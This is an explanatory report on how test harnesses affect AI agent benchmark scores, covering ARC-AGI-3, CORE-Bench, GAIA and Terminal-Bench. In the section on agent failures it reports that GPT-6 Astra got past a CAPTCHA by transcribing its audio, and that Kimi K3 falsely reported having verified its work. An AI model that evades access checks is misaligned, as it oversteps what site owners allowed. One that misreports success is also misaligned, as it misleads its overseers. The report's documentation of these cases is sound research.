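Models did less well on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but training it to choose a research direction is harder because success may take months to confirm. A single horizon based on automatically scored tasks is therefore a poor measure of a model's judgement.

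OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Fitting METR's curve to the October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Five months earlier, METR had estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

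Differences in models and tasks probably explain part of that gap, but much of it may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced researchers, an outside contractor might need 5 to 18 times as long, as contractors did with METR's code. Two hours of an OpenAI researcher's work would then correspond to 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. The agents also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

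## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two test setups, two scores

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, whereas METR had found little difference between its own harnesses and those of Anthropic and OpenAI. By November, the choice of harness also determined which company's model ranked first on ARC-AGI-3.

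### How the games work

ARC Prize, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently an agent learns something new (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game takes place on a 64 × 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The agent receives the grid, chooses one action and receives the new grid. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell.

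Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. It might find that a click rotates an arm, and later that the level ends when the arm touches a block of the same colour. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine what the agent learned in earlier ones, so an agent that has forgotten what it learned in level 2 is likely to struggle with level 5.

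ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for an annual competition. Official scores come from the semi-private games because developers can study the public games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

The score compares an agent's number of actions with the number people needed. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before. For each level, ARC Prize ranked those who completed it by their number of actions and took roughly the middle one as the baseline. The score for a level is

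(baseline actions / agent's actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level. ARC Prize stops the agent at about five times the baseline, where it would score 4%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so it costs money but no points.

Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, level 1 counts for 1/21 of the score and level 6 for 6/21. Agents that perform very differently can therefore get similar scores. An agent that completes all six levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%.

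### From 0.5% to 30.2% in four months

When the test came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The next models did not beat Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

ARC Prize described these as scores without a harness, because it gave the models no tools or strategies. A program still had to send the grids to the models and carry out their moves, and ARC Prize now calls this program the Standard harness. Its prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should win and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

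Around the beginning of June, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the prompt was changed to explicitly invite the model to carry useful information forward. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so some of the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% may have come from the new wording.

Much larger gains followed in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and, two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at high effort, one of several settings, so its best possible score may be higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 had no official score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic required users' data to be kept for a time, and ARC Prize would not run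 its unpublished games under that rule.

Opus 5 may have improved more at games like those in ARC-AGI-3 than at unfamiliar problems in general. The Decoder, a news site, reported results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said the results didn't rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

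### Retained reasoning and compaction

Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI staff examined Sol's attempts, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reports that much of the model's confusion came from how the harness handled its earlier text.

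Like other recent models, Sol reasons privately before it replies. After every action, the Standard harness kept the reply but discarded the private reasoning. For example, Sol might work out on move 10 that a blue block obstructs the exit and that clicking on the left moves the block. On move 11, it could see its past moves and any short notes in its replies. If the notes didn't mention the block, Sol would have to work this out again.

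The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 grids. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions. An agent near the end of that level would have lost the grids from the start of the level and from the five earlier levels, where it learned the rules.

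OpenAI reran Sol with two settings used in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history from one action to the next. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter version instead of deleting the oldest part. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

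This example uses invented numbers to show where such a saving comes from. Suppose a model uses 3,000 tokens to work out the rules of a game and 300 tokens to choose each move, and finishes in 50 moves. If it has to work out the rules again before every move, it writes 50 × 3,300 = 165,000 tokens. If it retains its reasoning about the rules, it writes 3,000 + 50 × 300 = 18,000 tokens. Good notes would avoid some of the repeated work even without retained reasoning.

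OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, Sol scored within ten points of the average tester. People fall short of 100% when they need more actions than the baseline or don't finish a game.

OpenAI published a score only for the two settings together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also used the public games. The Decoder reported the result as a claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5, but Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% come from different sets of games.

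A score on one set can't easily be converted into a score on the other. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the others, and Sol scored higher on them in the Standard harness (13.3% against 7.8%). But ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now calls them harder than the semi-private games and treats differences of up to 15 points as normal. A difference of that size could reverse an eight-point lead.

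### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in the Standard harness and in a new one called the Provider Adapter. The new harness uses the context features that a model's own developer provides. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at six effort settings:

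| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Every run with the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than every run with the Standard harness. Only two of the twelve runs are on the cost-accuracy frontier: the adapter at maximum effort, which cost the least, and the adapter at high effort, which scored highest.

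The adapter was cheaper mainly because Astra had less work to repeat. ARC Prize compared 167 pairings of a game and an effort setting, including public games, in which Astra solved the game in both harnesses. With the adapter, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Long failed runs in the Standard harness can't explain this saving because the comparison excludes failed runs, though they would add to the difference in total cost.

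The way a harness shortens its history may also affect the price. Dropping the oldest messages changes the beginning of the text with each call, so the server can reuse less of its earlier computation, as in the early version of Codex. If the Standard harness still did this in September, more of its input would have cost the full price. Compaction also changes the beginning, but only occasionally.

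In the adapter, cost fell steadily as reasoning effort rose, from $23,457 with no reasoning to $17,332 at maximum effort, although more effort usually costs more. A likely reason is that a model that reasons more needs fewer actions, and each action requires another call with a long history. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

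With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. If the "none" setting turns private reasoning off completely, the adapter had none to retain. The rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would then come mostly from better handling of old context, which suggests that compaction matters a great deal for Astra.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, twice its 17.5% with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, the model may do that work privately and lose it after the move. At higher effort it also loses that work, but it may be able to think enough to work things out again each time.

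Even the best run cost far more than human testers did. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $18 for a solved game. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize normally sets for a run.

### Why 99.9% can't be compared with 7.8%

OpenAI claimed at launch that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and many reports compared its 99.9% score with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in The Next Web, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses and that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

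With the same test setup, Astra scores 55 points higher than Sol. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter adds another 37 points. Anyone who compares Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% credits the model with both gains, although the second came from software that could also have helped Sol. The closest Sol result to Astra's 99.9% is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public games, and ARC Prize has no adapter score for Sol on the semi-private games.

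The 55 points may partly reflect better note-taking. In the Standard harness, a model preserves what it has worked out mainly in its visible notes, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. Astra used a kind of algebraic shorthand for positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", recorded the order in which to move two coloured mechanisms. Such notes take little space, and the model can act on them without repeating the reasoning that produced them.

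### November: a different leader in each harness

In November, ARC Prize tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in both harnesses. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives both of Fable's scores with their harnesses, and thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize on both of Astra's. With the earlier models, the official results are:

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
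|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking of the two companies' newest models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by 8.7 points in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 points in the Provider Adapter.

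Fable's lead in the Standard harness is more convincing than Astra's lead in the adapter. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so Astra's lead is little more than one game. In September, the original Astra's adapter scores varied by 3.2 points between effort settings. Fable's lead is almost five games. ARC Prize reports a single run instead of an average, so even this lead could shrink in a repeat, but it is much less likely to disappear than Astra's.

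The Standard harness is the same for both companies, so it gives a locked-harness comparison of models. The Provider Adapter combines each model with its own developer's features, so Astra's lead there is a result for an agent system. A buyer who plans to use those features may care more about the adapter score, but the two systems score 97.7% and 100%, so the choice between them should probably depend on price or another test.

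ARC Prize also keeps a list of results with one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and no column for the harness. It gives GPT-6 99.95% and GPT-5.6 7.78%, so readers can easily repeat the mistaken comparison from September. The scores for Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) must come from the adapter, because according to thezvi, Fable's 79% was the highest yet in the Standard harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% could have come from either setup.

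Only the leading models are close to saturating the test. Smaller and cheaper models remain well behind with any harness. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

### Should a test use the developer's settings?

OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way people use it. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long, and its products work the same way. A harness that deletes the reasoning tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for and that users of ChatGPT or Codex won't encounter. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but any customer can turn on the settings that keep the reasoning and summarize long conversations.

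Wiping a model's reasoning after each move also arguably makes the comparison with humans unfair. ARC Prize tries to give people and AI the same test, and every human tester could remember their earlier reasoning. A person who works out a rule on move 10, for example, normally remembers it on move 11. The model can write notes instead, but it has to select what to record before it is clear what later moves will require.

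ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a fair comparison requires a standard approach without provider-specific settings, The Decoder reported. If each developer supplied its own settings, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from better software around it. Retained reasoning poses a further problem because the developer hides it, so ARC Prize can't see what carries over from one move to the next.

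A standard harness may not be neutral either. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had. If so, some of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% in July may have come from the interface. ARC Prize could send every model the same prompt and still test them under different conditions, because some of the processing happens on each company's server.

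By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score. According to its post on Astra, one compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

### Harnesses built for the test

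Chollet accepts general settings more readily than harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder, he made this distinction in the July dispute, but it dates from the test's first days. In March, the company Symbolica published a high score from a harness in which one agent directs several others and receives short summaries of what they find. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the user lairv relayed the developers' statement that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at its prompts.

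Short summaries save space much as compaction does. Chollet objected to the advice about these particular games, not the summaries. If a person works out how ARC-AGI-3 games behave and writes that knowledge into a prompt, the score partly measures that person's intelligence.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper supports this view with an experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves. On a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

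ARC Prize concluded that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. The BP35 result fits that conclusion, but the TR87 result fits it less well. Neither game is among the three that the paper names as targets, so the harness appears to have helped a lot with one new game, TR87, and not at all with another, BP35. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play well in March, when its official score was 0.50%.

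By summer, harnesses built for the test had nearly solved the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced a harness called Schema. It has the model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against the moves so far and use it to plan the next ones. With Schema there are three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games:

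| Harness | Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema's score includes retries. Sol first played at its second-highest effort setting, then replayed at maximum effort every game on which it had scored below 80, and Zeng and colleagues kept the better result. They also had access to the public games while developing the harness. The retries are still unlikely to explain most of the 57-point difference. With a harness organising its work, Sol could do far more on these games than its official score suggested.

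Giving a model code tools is harder to justify than giving it better memory if the aim is a fair comparison with people. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness where it could run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. The human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

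The annual competition has since provided better evidence on whether systems built for the test can handle new games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. The contest uses the fully private games, so Tufa Labs can't have designed its system around them. Preparing for ARC-AGI-3 can therefore help a system play new games of the same kind, which weakens the conclusion ARC Prize drew from the Duke experiment. The result doesn't affect Chollet's main objection, because a system that plays these games well may be useless for anything else.

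General and specific harnesses are also hard to tell apart. In April, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the best ideas from specialised harnesses would move into the models' own interfaces, as step-by-step reasoning had. Ways of preserving and compressing context are moving in the same direction. Strands Agents, which makes a general toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with a method based on PRO-LONG. The agent keeps its history in a separate log and looks up only the parts it needs. Such a log would suit many long tasks, but the program that checks the agent's plans and carries out its moves had to fit these games.

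## GAIA and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: strong models in weak agents

In late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 42% of the tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The older Claude Opus 4.1 had completed 51%. About a week later, Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the same tasks in a different harness. Harnesses also had large effects on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, but CORE-Bench Hard is closer to the work people give to agents. A strong base model can make a weak agent because a long task gives it many chances to fail, and the harness affects how often it fails and whether it recovers.

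### Why small error rates matter on long tasks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, every step has to succeed, and failures are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 98% per step, the probability falls to 13%. The one-point difference per step would be hard to detect in a short test, but it makes the better model almost three times as likely to finish this task.

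Now put the weaker model in a harness that repairs four in five of its errors, for example by returning each error message so that the model can try again. Its unrepaired error rate falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and it finishes 67% of the time, well ahead of the stronger model without such a harness. In general, if a model fails on a share e of its steps and the harness repairs a share r of those failures, the chance of finishing n steps is

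(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

| Steps | 99% per step | 98% per step | 98% per step, four in five errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 67% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 45% |

The weaker model would match the stronger one if its harness repaired half of its errors. The model still matters, because the stronger one would finish 100 steps 82% of the time in the same harness. This calculation simplifies real work, where some errors do no harm and a wrong assumption at step 3 can spoil everything after it. An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it.

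### How a harness can hold back a strong model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence on these failures in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and added OpenAI's model in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, for a total of 66 combinations. They also compared logs of the same model attempting the same task in different harnesses.

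In one set of these logs, the researchers classified 192 signs of failure and the agents' responses. The models started 180 of the responses without prompting from the harness. When a model diagnosed the fault or made a targeted fix, it solved the problem in 116 of 133 cases. The models could usually repair an error they had detected, so the results depended heavily on whether the harness showed them the error.

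Kimi K3, for example, had to move a text box in a picture. In two harnesses, PI and openJiuwen, it started the image editor GIMP without an instruction to quit, so the command never finished. PI puts no time limit on commands, so the agent waited until the task's 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing quit instruction, found that GIMP had already saved the picture, checked it and finished in 11 minutes. In PI, 34 runs ended stuck in a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra was less affected because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands.

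Unfamiliar tools cause another kind of failure. In the OpenHands harness, Kimi repeatedly tried to edit a file without supplying the required text. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs this way. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. A model's training may explain such differences. Li and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score by 0.6 points in its developer's own harness, Qwen Code, and by 22.6 points in Codex, probably because the model had already learned Qwen Code's tools and had much more to learn about Codex's.

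A harness can also lose information, as the Standard harness did on ARC-AGI-3 when it discarded the model's reasoning. When Kimi ran in openJiuwen, the harness shortened the history in only one of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks. It cut about 834,000 tokens to 7,800 but kept the measured results, the rejected options and the next step. Interrupted replies were a bigger problem. If a model reaches the limit on reply length, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. This rescued 100 runs, 48 of which scored above zero.

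Agents also stop too early. Kimi failed 45 of the Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of those it ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a games console whose video output matched a reference picture exactly. Kimi compared frame 60 of its own simulation with frame 40 of the console's output, found no difference and reported success. openJiuwen prompted it to check again, and it repeated the faulty comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

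Small models often end a run without producing the required files. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, far below the frontier. Of 357 runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the agent had finished. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to check for the files before accepting the end of a run. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), an earlier paper on their own harness, found that such checks raised the average score by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the later paper, switching the checks off made no statistically clear difference at any model size.

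A model that stops too late wastes its budget, typically by repeating an action that doesn't work. When Wang and Huang removed a rule in Mingbird that blocks repeated actions, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41, and the model produced no output on eight of 18 tasks.

Making an agent continue can raise its score in ways its owner might not want. On one web task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated users, and asked the user to solve it. Two harnesses ended the run at that point, and it scored zero. The openJiuwen harness prompted the model to continue, and the model then transcribed the CAPTCHA's audio version, passed the test and got full marks.

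### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to separate the effects of models, harnesses and benchmarks. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Before then, researchers had tested four or more of the paper's models in the same harness on only two of its nine benchmarks:

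| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Use live websites | BrowserUse, SeeAct |
| AssistantBench | Research questions on the web | BrowserUse |
| GAIA | Answer questions using web search, files and reasoning | Open Deep Research |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce published results from a paper's code | CORE-Agent, Generalist |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyse and plot scientific data | Self-Debug |
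| SciCode | Write scientific algorithms | Tool Calling |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix reported faults in software | SWE-Agent, Generalist |
| USACO | Solve competitive programming problems | Episodic + Semantic |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | Generalist |

Most of these harnesses suit a single benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues wrote Generalist themselves to work on several.

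The nine models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have long since overtaken all of them. For the Online Mind2Web benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Opus 4.1, which would have cost an estimated $20,000 to run.

The leaderboard's software records the tokens in every model call and converts them to dollars, at prices that users can update. The most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weakest, was on it for seven. Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier from the point of zero cost and zero score, so the agent with the most accuracy per dollar is always on it, however low its score. Gemini's place on the frontier therefore doesn't make it a good choice for hard tasks.

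Agents with similar scores can cost very different amounts. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct scored 42% for $171, and Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse scored 40% for $1,577.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Most combinations had only one run, so chance alone would produce a similar count if effort made no difference. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant just 4,096 reasoning tokens. The result is good evidence that a little extra reasoning doesn't reliably help an agent, but it provides little evidence about the much larger amounts that current models use.

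Some failures in the logs had little to do with the model's ability. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In AssistantBench, the agent is supposed to return a blank answer if it can't find the information. But the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful, so some models submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked as wrong. Agents that checked their work with tools were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, although easy tasks may also be easier to check.

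Specialised harnesses usually scored higher. On CORE-Bench, for example, CORE-Agent beat Generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons. But on GAIA, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's website now shows Generalist in all three top places, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 74.5%. The team has stopped adding new models while it studies how reliable agents are.

### How Claude Code changed the CORE-Bench results

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the leaderboard's team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The team confirmed it and published a comparison of four models in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

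| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first in one harness and last in the other. Each result comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so its nine-point fall is a difference of four tasks and could be chance, but the 36-point rise for Opus 4.5 is a difference of 16 tasks. Opus 4.5 was also cheaper to run in Claude Code, at $87 compared with $169 in CORE-Agent, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

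Many reports give Opus 4.5 95%. The last 17 points came from corrected grading, not from the harness. The team found that the grader had rejected valid answers on eight tasks, and it removed a ninth task because the paper's data was no longer online. The team regraded only Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so the 95% isn't comparable with the other scores in the table.

The team offered two explanations for the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. METR's results suggest that CORE-Agent was the problem. On its tasks, Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple ReAct loop, so Claude Code doesn't seem to give the model a large advantage over every other harness. But METR used different tasks, and both explanations could be partly true.

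The team had planned the leaderboard assuming that one harness could serve many models fairly. After this result, it began looking for harnesses that suit particular models. It also pointed out that a company that trains models can tune them to its own harness, an advantage outside harness developers don't have.

### Five models in three harnesses on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the effect of the harness more systematically. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. It compared three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question. ReAct was the simplest harness. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans, carries out the steps and reviews progress in three separate roles. In Planner-then-Executor, the model writes a complete plan and then follows it in a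 fresh conversation. All the models ran with reasoning mode off.

Starace measured the gap between each model's best and worst harness. A fault in Anthropic's web-fetching tool crashed some of the Claude runs, so the Level 2 results come in two versions:

| Model | Level 1 gap, crashes excluded | Level 2 gap, crashes counted as failures | Level 2 gap, crashes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 20 points | 26 points |
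| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest effect is for Opus 4.7, which scores 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater, a difference of 28 points. The crashes mostly hit the two planning harnesses, so counting them as failures understates the benefit of planning. Excluding them may overstate it, because questions that need a lot of web fetching are probably harder than average. The true effect for Opus 4.7 is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points, which is still large.

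Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The three Claude models fit that prediction on the easier questions, where the gap falls from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus has the largest gap. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found that stronger models varied less between harnesses when 80% of the credit was enough to pass a task (a rank correlation of −0.73), but not when passing required full credit (+0.16).

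The best harness also differed between models. At Level 2, Gemini did best in Planner-then-Executor, scoring 86% at 23 cents per correct answer. At Level 1, Haiku scored only 23% in that harness, about half its score in its best one.

Planning may have helped by reducing the number of tool calls and improving recovery from errors, both of which should raise success on long tasks. At Level 2, agents made an average of 22 tool calls per question in ReAct, nine in Planner-Actor-Rater and six in Planner-then-Executor. After a tool error, they still reached the right answer in 38%, 57% and 51% of cases respectively. But ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser that needs several calls to read a page, while the planning harnesses had a search tool. The study therefore shows how much the whole harness matters but does not isolate the effect of planning.

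### Opus 4.5 in three harnesses on SpatialBench

Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialBench*, tested agents on 146 problems from spatial biology, which measures the activity of genes at each point in a piece of tissue. A typical problem is to identify the types of cell in a dataset. Each agent tried every problem three times, with these results and 95% intervals:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
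|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38.4% (31.3–45.4) | 28.3% (22.2–34.4) |
| Claude Code | 48.1% (40.9–55.3) | 45.1% (38.0–52.2) |
| Latch | 61.7% (55.3–68.1) | – |

Changing the harness raised Opus 4.5's score by 23 points, more than twice its lead over Sonnet 4.5 in the basic harness. Sonnet in Claude Code scored higher than Opus in the basic harness, though the intervals overlap.

Workman and colleagues, who wrote the benchmark, work for LatchBio, the company that makes the Latch harness. LatchBio's engineers knew what kind of problem to expect, so the 61.7% may overstate how well Latch would do on an outsider's test. This concern doesn't apply to the ten-point gain from Claude Code, which another company built for programming.

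The basic harness may have done worse partly because the agent stopped too soon. Opus 4.5 averaged fewer than three steps. It solved 26% of problems when it answered after one step and 50% when it took six or more. Latch and Claude Code helped most on problems that need several rounds of programming, such as grouping similar cells, where the score rose from 33% in the basic harness to 60% in Claude Code and 66% in Latch.

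More steps didn't help every model. xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 made about seven formatting errors per problem, and all 119 of their runs that reached the 100-step limit failed.

### Do models keep their rank when the harness changes?

If every model gained equally from a better harness, harnesses would change the scores and leave the ranking alone. The results of Li and colleagues on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 show something different:

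| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

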